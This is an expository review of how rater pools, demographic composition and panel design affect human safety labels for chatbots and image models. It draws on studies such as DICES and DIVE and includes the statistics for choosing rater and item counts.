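One explanation for the disagreement is that only the experts know the policy. Wang and colleagues measured agreement between the two groups with cross-replication reliability, which was 0.20 overall, 0.40 for political affiliation and only 0.13 for company policy. Crowd raters cited company policy about as often as the experts did, but for different conversations, as one would expect if they were guessing at the rules. In one case, a user celebrated the Fourth of July with fireworks and the chatbot joined in. The experts called this unsafe because fireworks are regulated. American fireworks laws differ from state to state, so many raters would have had no reason to think of regulation.

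The experts may also have noticed harms that the crowd overlooked. They cited bias about inherited attributes, such as race, about twice as often as the crowd (24.6% vs. 11.6%), and bias about gender or sexuality about four times as often (11.5% vs. 2.8%). When a user asked why Asian people are "so scrawny", the chatbot replied that it might not be the best one to ask and asked why the user wanted to know. Seventy of the 104 crowd raters considered this safe, but a professional reviewer might object that the chatbot didn't challenge the stereotype.

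But the experts' labels may also reflect one view of safety shared by a few people with the same employer. Five colleagues who verify a label do not provide the same evidence as five people who label the conversation independently. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, raters chose a label much more often when it was suggested to them, and experts may also hesitate to overrule a colleague. The dataset does not describe the experts' backgrounds, and a single verified label does not show how often they disagreed at first.

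Conversations about gender and sexism give this second explanation some support. Cross-replication reliability on them was only 0.08, yet the share of crowd raters who objected varied relatively little between conversations. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the crowd consistently seeing these conversations differently, rather than being confused by them. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Case for Moving Beyond “Gold Data” in AI Safety Evaluation*, a shorter version of the study, that company experts cannot be expected to know what safety means to every group of users, and that crowd raters can supply this knowledge from experience.

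That argument is reasonable, but the DICES figures don't fit it very well. If experts often missed harms that ordinary people notice, there should be many conversations that the crowd called unsafe and the experts called safe, but there were only about 14. Replacing the experts with a crowd majority would have made the labels more permissive, which is probably not what most advocates of diverse rater pools want. The low number doesn't show that the experts caught everything, though, because a majority vote can hide a minority with a good reason to object.

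The comparison also cannot establish which side was right, because DICES has no third judgment to settle disagreements. The same problem arose for other labelling tasks in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), which cites earlier work in which medical experts did not always label text better than crowd workers. When experts and crowd workers disagreed in the 2018 study, one of its authors made the final decision, which helps only as far as readers trust that author.

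Evaluators could test the two explanations against each other by giving crowd raters the written policy and having them judge the 119 disputed conversations again, while several experts label the same conversations independently. If the crowd's labels moved towards the experts', ignorance of the policy was the main cause. If the experts disagreed among themselves, their original label hid a difference of opinion.

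Until somebody does this, evaluators should use expert labels if they want to apply a policy and crowd labels if they want to survey opinion. Wang and colleagues suggest combining the two, with experts labelling matters of current policy and crowd raters labelling broader questions of social acceptability.

### Sending items to the most sensitive group

The DICES crowd can look much more lenient or much stricter than the experts, depending on the rule for merging votes. By majority vote, 24% of the conversations count as unsafe. *Diversity-Aware Annotation for Conversational AI Safety* (Parrish, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) reports that the figure is 80% if objections from 15% of the raters are enough, and 92% if 10% are enough.

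Parrish and colleagues prefer a low threshold so that anything that might be unsafe gets a closer review. But a panel of five can easily miss an objection that only one person in ten would raise. Their solution, *diversity-aware assignment*, is to identify which group is most sensitive to a kind of content and send more of that content to its members.

They tested the idea by simulation on the smaller DICES collection. In each of 1,000 runs, they set aside 50 conversations as a pilot. They used the whole pool's votes on these, counting the pool as 120 people, to identify which demographic group most often voted "unsafe" for each type of harm, such as racial or medical content. They then drew five raters for each of the remaining 300 conversations, with at least three from the group identified for that type of harm and the others at random from the rest of the pool. For comparison, they also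 drew five raters entirely at random.

A panel flagged a conversation if at least one of its five members called it unsafe. The conversation's reference label was "unsafe" if at least 10% of the whole pool called it unsafe. *Recall* is the share of unsafe conversations that the panels flagged, and *precision* is the share of flagged conversations that were unsafe.

| Threshold for the reference label | Measure | Random panels | Diversity-aware panels |
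|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the pool | Recall | 79.5% | 83.0% |
| 10% of the pool | Precision | 96.5% | 96.3% |
| 15% of the pool | Recall | 83.9% | 87.1% |
| 15% of the pool | Precision | 88.8% | 88.3% |

With the 10% threshold, recall rose in about 85% of the runs. The high precision is less meaningful than it seems because 92% of the conversations were unsafe under that threshold, so a panel that flagged every conversation would have had 92% precision and 100% recall.

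The gain is also modest for the number of ratings required. Parrish and colleagues point out that the method needs about 7,500 ratings instead of the 42,000 in the full dataset, but 6,000 of those go into the pilot. Spread evenly, 7,500 ratings would provide 21 random raters per conversation. If one objection is still enough to flag a conversation, 21 raters would catch at least 89% of the unsafe ones, more than the diversity-aware panels did, though they would also raise more false alarms. The method makes more sense for a large dataset. With 10,000 conversations, the pilot's 6,000 ratings would provide less than one extra rater per conversation. Even then, the benefit would be limited, since adding a sixth random rater would raise recall by at least two points.

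A more basic objection is that evaluators who seek out the people most likely to object to an item will record more objections. In the example of the group that makes up 10% of the population, a random panel of five has about an 86% chance of containing at least one person who flags the item. If three of the five come from the sensitive group, the chance rises to about 97%, although the item is no more dangerous. If an evaluator rated one chatbot's answers with random panels and another's with diversity-aware panels, the second chatbot would look worse even if its answers were just as safe.

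The objection rules out using such panels to measure how often a system is unsafe, but it is weaker when the purpose is to find problems. Hospitals screen high-risk patients more often without assuming that they represent the public. Parrish and colleagues also compared the panels with the views of the whole pool rather than those of the sensitive group, so a concern that hardly any other raters shared would have counted as a false alarm. Their threshold was low, however, so few conversations were safe enough for a false alarm to occur.

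The simulation's results also might not hold for newly recruited raters, because the pilot and the test used different conversations but the same people. The unfiltered pool had only 16 multiracial raters, for instance, so a few unusually strict individuals could make that group look sensitive to some type of harm in the pilot and then raise recall in the test. To rule this out, evaluators would need to choose the group with one set of raters and test the panels with another.

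### Choosing raters while the ratings come in

Other researchers choose raters during annotation instead of after a pilot. The idea comes from *active learning*, in which a model selects the items people label next. In *ACTOR* (2023), the model selects both the item and the rater. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024) makes choosing the rater a separate step and tests it on hate speech, moral values and safety judgments. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) adds that the procedure must decide whether to ask a person or a language model.

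These methods are meant to train a model with fewer labels. An evaluator who wants to publish a safety rate also has to correct for choosing raters unevenly. If the evaluator knows each rater's chance of selection, they can use *inverse probability weighting*, which divides each vote by that chance.

Suppose that the population consists of 1,000 people, 100 of them in the sensitive group. The evaluator asks half of the group and a tenth of everyone else, which makes 50 and 90 people. As before, 60% of the group and 30% of the others flag the item, so there are 30 and 27 "unsafe" votes. Without a correction, 57 of 140 people object, or about 41%. With it, each vote from the group counts twice and each other vote ten times:

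(30 × 2 + 27 × 10) ÷ 1,000 = 33%

This is the representative score again, although the evaluator deliberately asked more of the people who were likely to object.

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) combines this correction with predictions from a language model. The model first rates every text. The researchers then collect some human ratings at random and use them to estimate which demographic groups the model's ratings are furthest off for. In the next batches, they ask more people from those groups and update the estimate after each batch. Finally, they use the human ratings to correct the model's and calculate an average for each group.

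They tested the method on existing ratings of how polite emails were and how offensive Reddit comments were. GPT-5.2 was least accurate at predicting the ratings of people over 50. The table shows how many percentage points the estimates were from the group averages in the full data.

| Task | Ages | Raters chosen at random | More raters from badly predicted groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | Over 50 | 13.63 | 11.23 |
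| Politeness | Average of all age groups | 6.35 | 7.10 |
| Offensiveness | Over 50 | 5.64 | 5.24 |
| Offensiveness | Average of all age groups | 3.86 | 6.04 |

The method improved estimates for people over 50, as intended, but random selection gave better results on average across the age groups. The total number of ratings was fixed, so each extra rating from an older person meant one fewer from somebody else. Mehrotra and colleagues say they aim to improve estimates for particular groups, not overall. For offensiveness, the gain of 0.4 points for older people seems too small to justify an extra 2.2 points of average error.

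For offensiveness, both ways of choosing human raters worked much better than using GPT-5.2 alone. Their confidence intervals contained the group average 95% of the time. Without human ratings, the model's intervals did so at most 53% of the time, and only 13% when it was told to answer as a member of the group. Human ratings helped much less for politeness. With or without a few examples to follow, GPT-5.2 alone was off by about 7.5 points on average, close to the averages in the table.

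The method chooses raters by their group's record with the language model and ignores what each text is about, so it would not learn to assign racist jokes to one group and medical advice to another. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) comes closer to choosing item by item, but it decides only whether to rely on an automated judge or use an expensive rater, such as a person. It saves the most when some items are much harder than others. Neither method has been shown to pick the right people for each item in a live safety evaluation.

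Parrish and colleagues could use the same weights to estimate what share of the pool objects to a conversation, since their random draws give everyone some chance of selection. The weights would not correct their "unsafe" labels, because a conversation gets that label if even one person on the panel objects, and that is not an average that weights can adjust. An evaluator who wants to find problems and also measure how common they are would have to keep the individual votes and report the weighted share separately from the list of flagged conversations.

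## How much demographic groups explain

The make-up of a rater pool can change a safety score only if different groups judge the same items differently. Raters of different genders, ages and ethnicities give different ratings on average, but these differences are small compared with those between people in the same group. Researchers disagree about how much the group differences matter.

### What DIVE collected

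Rastogi and colleagues built their image dataset, DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation), to measure such differences. Each of its 1,000 items consists of a prompt and the image a model produced from it. The items come from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge in which people looked for harmless-sounding prompts that lead to harmful images. Of these items, 450 concern bias, 300 sexually explicit imagery and 250 violence. Many of the prompts are bland, such as "a group of typical scientists" or "Children in car".

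For DIVE, the team preferred images that had divided earlier raters. In the original challenge, all six judgments were "unsafe" for about 44% of the images. In DIVE, that is true of only 55 of the 1,000 images, while 165 have an even split. For another 366, the submitter called the image unsafe and all five policy raters called it safe. DIVE therefore shows how groups differ on doubtful images, but provides little evidence about plainly harmful ones.

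The 30 groups combine two genders, three age bands (18 to 27, 28 to 43, and 44 or older) and five ethnic groups (Black, East Asian, Latinx, South Asian and White). The paper gives two totals for the ratings from its 637 people, 35,164 and 31,980. The larger total seems to include five harmless images that each person saw as an attention check, because subtracting five ratings per person leaves 31,979. The smaller total works out at about 32 ratings per image. The paper also gives a range of 20 to 30 raters per image, which fits the number of groups represented better than the number of people.

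### Small average differences

To compare two groups, Rastogi and colleagues calculated the probability that a rating from one group is higher than a rating from the other. A value of 0.50 means no difference. They compared only ratings of images on the same topic by people who matched on the other traits.

| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women higher than men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
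| Black raters higher than White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Ages 18 to 27 higher than 44 or older | 0.503 | 0.502 |

This kind of statistic normally counts a tie as half. If 40% of comparisons are ties, a value of 0.55 means the woman gives the higher score in 35% of comparisons and the man in 25%. On a scale from 0 to 4, women's average score for harm to themselves was 1.08 and men's was 0.85. Black raters averaged 1.20 and White raters 0.77, the widest gap between any two ethnic groups.

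The gaps roughly halved when raters judged how harmful *others* would find the image. Women then averaged 1.33 and men 1.24, while Black raters averaged 1.35 and White raters 1.15. An evaluator who asks only about "people in general" will therefore find smaller group differences than one who asks raters for their own reactions.

All the differences in the table are statistically significant, even the 0.503 for age, which is far too small to matter in practice. With about 32,000 ratings, a test can detect almost any difference. The results may also be less certain than the test suggests if it treats the roughly 50 ratings from each person as independent, because someone who finds one image harmful is more likely to find the next one harmful.

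### Agreement within groups

A group can give higher scores on average without its members agreeing about which images are harmful. Rastogi and colleagues therefore also calculated the group association index (GAI), which is agreement within a group divided by the group's agreement with everyone else. They calculated it using the higher of each rater's two harm scores.

| Group | Alpha within the group | Agreement with everyone else | GAI |
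|---|---|---|---|
| Black, all ages | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Black, 18 to 27 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.38 |
| Black, 28 to 43 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1.29 |
| Black, 44 or older | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.06 |
| White, 18 to 27 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.19 |
| South Asian women | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| White women | 0.29 | 0.26 | 1.14 |
| All women | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| Latinx, 44 or older | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| East Asian, 44 or older | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.83 |

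The researchers tested 41 groups. Twelve had a GAI that would be significant in a single test, compared with about two expected by chance. After correction for multiple tests, only three remained significant: Black raters overall and the two younger groups of Black raters. One sentence in the paper attributes the high value for Black raters to low agreement within the group, but the paper's figures show that Black raters agreed with each other slightly more than with everyone else.

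The paper has only weak evidence for its conclusion that people who share several traits form more cohesive groups than people who share one. It claims more cohesion for groups that share all three traits, but the GAI results combine only two at a time. The average GAI is 1.05 across the 15 combinations of age and ethnicity, compared with 1.04 for the five ethnic groups. Splitting the ethnic groups by age made the values vary more without raising them much, and some of that variation would be expected by chance in smaller groups. Young Black raters are an exception, since their result remained significant after the correction.

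Even their alpha was only 0.33, however. Someone who recruited nothing but young Black raters would still get a great deal of disagreement.

### Five raters from one group

Rastogi and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how often group differences would change a verdict. For each image, they drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set and checked whether each average was above a threshold for "unsafe". They repeated this 100 times and kept the images that one side flagged and the other passed in at least half of the draws.

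The largest differences involved bias. Black, Latinx and South Asian panels each flagged 24 to 28 bias images that panels of other raters passed, or about 5% to 6% of the 450. White panels passed 17 bias images that panels of other raters flagged. Women flagged 9 to 14 more images than men in each category of harm, and also flagged most of the images that men did.

Some of the ethnic differences could be luck, because each ethnic group supplied only about six ratings per image. Repeating the draw 100 times does not help much when each draw picks five of the same six people. Suppose people in every group have a 40% chance of flagging an image. An evaluator has six South Asian raters and 25 others, and ten of the 25 flag the image. At least four of the six South Asian raters will flag it about 18% of the time. When they do, any five of the six produce a majority for "unsafe", while five raters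 drawn from the other 25 vote "safe" in about 70% of draws. The image would then count as a difference between groups, even though their members are equally likely to flag it.

The simulation averaged scores instead of counting votes, so this example doesn't give the error rate for DIVE. Part of the difference between ethnic groups is probably real, because luck should not make White panels miss images while the panels of three other ethnic groups catch extra ones. Shuffling the raters' group labels and rerunning the simulation would show how much of the difference is real. The gender result is less vulnerable to luck because women and men each supplied about 16 ratings per image.

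### Why identity predicts individuals poorly

Even if women rate images as more harmful on average, a particular woman may not rate an image as more harmful than a particular man does. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is called the *ecological fallacy*.

Demographic groups can differ on average even when their members disagree widely with one another. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a language model's answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Yet raters within each group agreed only weakly about toxicity, with an alpha of 0.38 among both women and men, 0.35 among White raters, 0.44 among Black raters, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. Political orientation and ethnicity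 had no significant effect on toxicity ratings, although they did affect how sensitive and emotionally aware people found the answers.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether a rater's demographic group helps predict that person's ratings. Their sample contained about 112,000 toxicity ratings by 5,002 people and came from the collection of 107,620 online comments that Mishra and colleagues also used. Their basic model had a separate component for each rater, trained on that person's own ratings. A second version added components shared by everyone in the same group, such as all women. A control version had the same number of shared components, but assigned raters to groups at random.

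The real groups were no more useful than the random ones. With gender groups, all three versions had an F1 score of about 0.62 when predicting women's ratings and about 0.68 when predicting men's, and none of the differences was significant. Grouping by age, education or sexual orientation made no significant difference either.

This was a hard test for demographics because the model had already learned from each person's past ratings. A group label could help only if it added information missing from those ratings. The 2023 paper acknowledges that group traits might still be useful as base rates, or starting guesses, for people with no known ratings.

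A later study, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), tested that possibility and found almost no benefit. It combined five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and safety, with a total of 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. The safety dataset was the smaller DICES collection. The researchers trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict how a particular person would rate a text. They gave it either the text alone or the text plus the rater's demographic traits (age, gender, race and education), an identifying number, or both.

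When the model had seen other ratings by the same people, adding their demographics improved its predictions a little, and adding each person's identifying number improved them much more. Adding both worked no better than adding the number alone. When the model had to predict the ratings of new people, adding demographics to the text made a negligible improvement. The researchers traced this difference to people whose combination of traits was unique in the data. For them, a description such as "Black woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree" identified a single person, so the model had learned about that person rather than about a group.

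The model may have missed a real pattern. The DICES collection, for example, has only 104 raters, so the model had data on very few people with each combination of traits. But the result was the same in all five datasets, including one with 1,481 raters, and it fits the small effect that *PluriHarms* found for raters' traits. An evaluator who wants to know how a person rates harm should ask that person to rate some items.

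### How a small difference changes labels

A rater's demographic group can be a weak predictor of their individual ratings and still noticeably affect safety labels, because a majority vote can turn a small difference in opinion between groups into a larger difference in verdicts.

Suppose that 55% of women and 45% of men would flag a borderline image. Guessing each person's vote from their gender would be right 55% of the time, and gender would explain 1% of the variance in the votes. But a panel of five women deciding by majority vote would label the image unsafe about 59% of the time, compared with 41% for a panel of five men. With panels of 25, the figures would be about 69% and 31%.

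The effect depends on how many items are borderline. If 10% of women and 5% of men would flag an image, panels of five from either group would almost always call it safe. If, as above, 55% of women and 45% of men would flag each of 200 images in a set of 1,000, and the rest were clear, female panels would label about 37 more images unsafe than male panels would, making the violation rate nearly four percentage points higher.

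Both sides are right about different uses of demographic data. Group membership is a poor substitute for asking people what they think, and a language model told to answer "as a Latinx woman" has little information to work from. But an evaluator who reports a rate based on majority votes still has reason to balance the panels demographically. DIVE offers limited support for this. Its simulation found that verdicts changed on a few percent of the images, which had been chosen because they were contested. The effect would be smaller on a benchmark with mostly clear answers.

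### Combined categories in DICES

Comparing women with men, and then Black raters with White raters, can miss effects that depend on both traits. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, looked for such effects in both DICES collections, with 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. They used *multilevel models*, which allow for some raters being stricter than others and some conversations being worse than others:

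tendency to say "unsafe" = overall level + this rater's strictness + this conversation's level + effects of the rater's traits

Without the terms for rater and conversation, one strict woman's ratings of hundreds of conversations could look like strong evidence about women in general. The fuller models also let the effect of gender, age or education differ between ethnic groups.

Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect on its own. In the model, there was an 89% probability that women and men differed in the estimated direction, but only a 38% probability that the difference was large. The effect of gender varied by ethnicity, which averaging over all women would hide. White and South Asian women reported more safety problems than men in the same ethnic group, while East Asian women reported fewer than East Asian men. The odds of calling a conversation unsafe were 53.5% lower for East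 Asian women than for White men.

Age had a strong effect in the models, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction. Its results section reports that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, while its discussion describes younger raters as more likely to answer "unsafe".

Homan and colleagues also suspected that raters of colour respond more strongly than White raters when a conversation is more harmful. South Asian raters' chance of calling a conversation safe fell from 63% in the first round of data collection to 11% in the third, which had a higher share of unsafe conversations. White raters' chance of calling one unsafe rose only from 7% to 13%. But the third round also had a shorter form and no raters in India, so this comparison is inconclusive.

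A better test used experts' ratings of how harmful each conversation was. It clearly supported the suspicion only for Indigenous raters, whose chance of saying "unsafe" rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones. For White raters, the two figures differed by 11 percentage points. But the Indigenous group had only ten members, from peoples as different as Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders.

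With groups this small, one or two raters can produce a large apparent difference. Homan and colleagues estimate that Indigenous raters with no more than a high school education were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report unsafe content. The 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so the data are compatible with no difference.

Multilevel models don't automatically solve this problem. They can pull extreme estimates for small groups towards the average, which some researchers hope will remove chance findings, but *Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand Intersectionality* warns that this requires assumptions that are likely to fail. Homan and colleagues' models pool information in this way for raters and conversations, but do little pooling for combinations of traits. Adding the combinations didn't change the share of variation that the main model explained (60.4%), though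 other measures of fit improved slightly.

Findings about particular demographic combinations may not carry over to other datasets. Asian women had a GAI of 0.54 in the DICES data, while in DIVE the GAI was 1.05 for East Asian women and 1.15 for South Asian women. The tasks and categories differ, so these results don't contradict each other, but evaluators should not assume that either will hold for a new set of items.

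### Culture and values

Country of origin may matter in ways that age, gender and ethnicity do not capture. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) found that only eight of 1,062 candidate safety datasets record both demographics and geography. They assigned each rater to a cultural zone, such as Latin America or Confucian countries, using a map based on the World Values Survey. The map places countries along two axes, from traditional to secular values and from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression.

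The table shows how much of the variation between raters in each dataset was explained by adding demographics, cultural zones or both to a multilevel model that contained only raters and items. Results in parentheses were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Dataset and task | Demographics alone | Cultural zones alone | Zones added to demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE, harmful images | 8.9% | 2.6% | (none) |
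| CulturalFrames, stereotypes in images | (4.4%) | 18.4% | 18.5% |
| PRISM, chatbot conversations | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| DICES, larger collection | 7.4% | 7.6% | 6.5% |
| NLPositionality, hate speech | (10.5%) | (1.7%) | (2.1%) |
| D3, offensive language | 0.8% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| CREHate, toxic language | 5.6% | (0.4%) | 1.1% |
| Severity, harmful topics | 1.6% | 3.3% | 3.2% |

Cultural zones improved the predictions beyond demographics in six of the eight datasets. They added nothing in DIVE, probably because all its raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom and ethnicity already provided some of the same information. The demographic effect in DIVE remained in a model that accounts for repeated ratings by the same person, which resolves the doubt about the original significance tests.

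In most of the datasets, though, neither kind of information explained even a tenth of the variation between raters. The large figure for CulturalFrames is hard to interpret because raters from each culture judged their own set of images. In DICES, the cultural comparison is between raters in India and the United States, so it also includes any differences in how they were recruited or how they read English.

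Saakyan and colleagues also estimated how many items a culturally narrow pool would mislabel. They divided the map into four quadrants. For each item, they calculated the probability that a majority in one quadrant would consider it unsafe while majorities in all the others would consider it safe. They called the item *culturally sensitive* if this probability exceeded 0.5. In one example, all five raters from the traditional, self-expression quadrant objected to a post attacking the Catholic Church, and none of the eight from the secular, self-expression quadrant did.

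About 10% of items met the definition in most of the datasets, including 123 of 887 in DIVE and 130 of 990 in DICES. This is a share of all the items tested, although the paper sometimes describes it as the share of unsafe items that a narrow pool would miss. The number of items affected would also depend on which group was missing. In DIVE, it would be 85 without the traditional, survival quadrant and two without the traditional, self-expression quadrant.

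Chance probably accounts for some of these items, because a quadrant needs only three raters to be included. Suppose 40% of people everywhere would flag an item, and three raters from one quadrant and five from another judge it. The item would have about a 25% chance of counting as culturally sensitive under the paper's formula, even though the two quadrants hold the same views. Larger panels and clearer items would lower that chance. When the researchers raised the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7, the share of sensitive items fell to about 3%.

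The map also gives each country a single position, so every rater from Brazil gets the same one, whether devout or atheist. Using it to predict individual ratings is another case of the ecological fallacy. Saakyan and colleagues cite earlier findings that a rater's own moral values predict safety labels better than demographics do, but note that measuring those values is costly. Asking raters a few questions about religion, authority and free speech at the start of a task would measure their values more directly than asking for their country of birth.

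### What the categories leave out

DIVE recruited only women and men because its platform, Prolific, could not supply enough people of other genders for every combination of age and ethnicity. Its ethnic groups also follow Prolific's categories, in which "South Asian" includes Southeast Asians and "East Asian" includes people from the Middle East. Homan and colleagues put Middle Eastern and North African raters in "Other", so the same person could count as East Asian in DIVE and as "Other" in their study.

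A model can also find an effect for a small, mixed group, such as "Other" in DICES. Its seven members were four raters from the Middle East or North Africa, one who chose "other" and two who preferred not to answer. The model estimated that they were 2.6 times as likely as White raters not to call a conversation safe, with a 96% probability that the difference was real. It is hard to say how an evaluator could use that finding, since these raters had little in common except that they fitted no other category.

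Labels such as "Black" and "Latinx" also have different histories in different countries. DIVE accepted raters living in the United States or the United Kingdom, and a Black rater in Atlanta may see a stereotype in an image that a Black rater in London does not recognise. Raters' comments can reveal such differences when their scores cannot. *Just a Strange Pic*, by Wang, Díaz and colleagues, studied 5,372 open-ended comments, the same number as DIVE contains. It argues that safety judgments involve personal, social and cultural perceptions as well as developers' fixed lists of harms.

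DIVE's raters were also not typical of their demographic groups. They were fluent in English, had at least a technical or community college education and had a record of approved work on Prolific. They had also agreed in advance to take part in studies with harmful content, and could skip any image after reading the prompt. The people most upset by such images may have stayed away. If more women than men stayed away, the real gender difference would be larger than the one DIVE measured.

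## How many raters and how many test items

Evaluators can afford only a limited number of ratings. With 1,750 ratings, they could have five people judge 350 items each or 25 people judge 70 items each. If they repeated the test with new items and new raters, the score from one design could change much more than the score from the other.

### The error in an average score

Suppose that the same K raters judge all N items, and that the score is the share of their votes that are "unsafe". Votes vary because some items are worse than others and some raters are stricter than others. A residual covers everything else, such as slips and one rater's particular reaction to one item. If the items and raters are random draws from large pools, then

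variance of the score = item variance ÷ N + rater variance ÷ K + residual variance ÷ (N × K)

The residual is new for every vote, so it averages out over all N × K votes. A rater's strictness affects every vote that person casts, so adding raters reduces its effect but adding items does not.

The table uses invented variances of 0.10 for items, 0.02 for raters and 0.12 for the residual. A rater variance of 0.02 means a rater's share of "unsafe" votes typically differs from the average rater's by about 14 percentage points (√0.02 ≈ 0.14). The standard error is the square root of the sum of the three parts.

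| Items (N) | Raters (K) | Ratings | Item part | Rater part | Residual part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 5 | 1,750 | 0.00029 | 0.00400 | 0.00007 | 0.066 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 0.00010 | 0.00400 | 0.00002 | 0.064 |
| 70 | 25 | 1,750 | 0.00143 | 0.00080 | 0.00007 | 0.048 |

With five raters, going from 350 items to 1,000 takes 3,250 more ratings and lowers the standard error only from 6.6 to 6.4 percentage points, because most of the error comes from having so few raters. Using 25 raters and 70 items lowers it to 4.8 points with the same number of ratings as five raters and 350 items.

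For a fixed number of ratings, the standard error is lowest when

K = √(number of ratings × rater variance ÷ item variance)

With 1,750 ratings, that means about 19 raters and 92 items, for a standard error of 4.7 points. This is hardly better than 25 raters and 70 items, so evaluators need only a rough estimate of the variances, which they can get from a pilot in which several people rate the same items. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends running the pilot before choosing the numbers of raters and items, an approach that comes from generalizability theory, a branch of educational testing.

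The formula applies to the share of individual votes. For a violation rate based on majority votes, evaluators can instead resample items and raters from the pilot data many times and see how much the rate varies.

Error bars often leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of raters. An evaluator with 350 items and five raters might average the votes for each item and compute the standard error from the spread of those averages. This would give 1.9 points instead of 6.6, because the strictness of the same five people shifts all 350 averages together and so doesn't show up in their spread.

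Evaluators can also use more raters without collecting more ratings. If they split the 350 items into seven batches of 50 and give each batch to a different group of five people, each item still gets five ratings, but 35 people contribute to the score and the standard error falls to 3.0 points. Readers therefore need to know the size of the rater pool as well as the number of ratings per item.

### Comparing two models

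Developers often want to know whether a new model is safer than the old one, rather than what its exact score is. If the same raters judge both models' answers to the same prompts, a strict rater raises both models' harm scores. Subtracting one score from the other cancels that effect, along with the effect of a prompt that makes both models look worse.

Reactions to one model in particular do not cancel. Suppose model A refuses harmful requests with a lecture and model B refuses them with a joke. A rater who dislikes jokes about serious subjects will mark down only B. A prompt may also happen to trip up only one of the models. The variance of the difference between the scores is therefore

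2 × (item-by-model variance ÷ N + rater-by-model variance ÷ K + residual variance ÷ (N × K))

with a factor of 2 because both models contribute. Suppose that 0.04 of the item variance and 0.004 of the rater variance are specific to a model, and that the rest is common to both. With 350 prompts and five raters, the standard error of the difference is 4.4 points. If each model had its own prompts and its own five raters, it would be 9.3 points.

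A rater's strictness cancels completely in a comparison of two models only if it adds the same amount to both scores. A rater who calls every answer unsafe gives both models a violation rate of 100%, which hides part of the difference that other raters see. Strictness also changes each model's own score, so it matters to a developer who has to keep a violation rate below a fixed limit.

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) used professional translators' ratings of machine translation systems to calculate the chance that every significant difference between systems in one study would point in the same direction in a repeat of the study. For English to German, this chance roughly doubled when the same person rated every system's translation of a document, compared with assigning translations to raters without this rule.

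### The chance of detecting a difference

*Statistical power* is the probability that a test will detect a real difference. Researchers commonly aim for at least 80%. Suppose people in the whole rater pool would call 40% of the old model's answers unsafe and 30% of the new model's. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the evaluators use the usual 5% significance threshold, the shared design, with a standard error of 4.4 points, has a power of about 62%. The design with separate prompts and raters has a power of about 19%, so it would usually miss a ten-point improvement.

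Collecting the 1,750 ratings per model from 13 raters on roughly 130 prompts would raise the power of the shared design to about 78%. The best number of raters is 13 here, rather than the 19 for a single model's score, because much of the variation between raters cancels out.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) explains that small tests can exaggerate the differences they detect. Suppose that 65% of people prefer one chat system to another. A survey of 100 people would detect the preference more than 80% of the time, while a survey of 25 would detect it only about 30% of the time. For the smaller survey's result to be significant, at least 18 of the 25 people (72%) must choose the preferred system, so every survey of that size that correctly detects the preference will exaggerate it.

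Card and colleagues also examined 117 comparisons between language systems in 41 papers from a 2019 conference. The most common design had three ratings per item, and 69% of the comparisons used 100 items or fewer. They simulated such studies using estimates of the variation between raters and items from several larger datasets. With the variation typical of most of those datasets, a study with three raters and 100 items had adequate power to detect only differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of these studies were not safety tests, but a safety benchmark with the same design would have the same problem if its raters varied as much.

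### Simulating a comparison

Simulation lets researchers test thousands of combinations of N and K without paying raters. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) used it for numerical ratings, and *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) extended it to categories such as "safe" and "unsafe". The two papers come from largely the same team, and both were published in final form in 2026.

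The "models" in these simulations do not chat. They rate items, as an automated judge does, and the better model is the one whose ratings look more like people's. Each simulation goes through the following steps:

1. Fit probability distributions to a real dataset, to describe how items differ and how people's ratings of one item vary.
2. Draw N imaginary items and K ratings of each. These ratings are the reference pool.
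3. Draw K ratings per item for model A from the same distributions, so that A imitates the pool perfectly.
4. Draw K ratings per item for model B from slightly altered distributions.
5. Score both models against the reference pool and record by how much A beats B.
6. Mix the two models' distributions at random to create two equally good models, and record the gap between their scores.
7. Repeat the drawing many times and calculate how often the gap between equal models is at least as large as the gap between A and B.

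The last figure is an estimated p-value. If it is below 0.05, the researchers count that combination of N and K as large enough. This test is slightly less demanding than it sounds, because an average p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a power of about 75% if the gaps follow normal distributions with the same spread.

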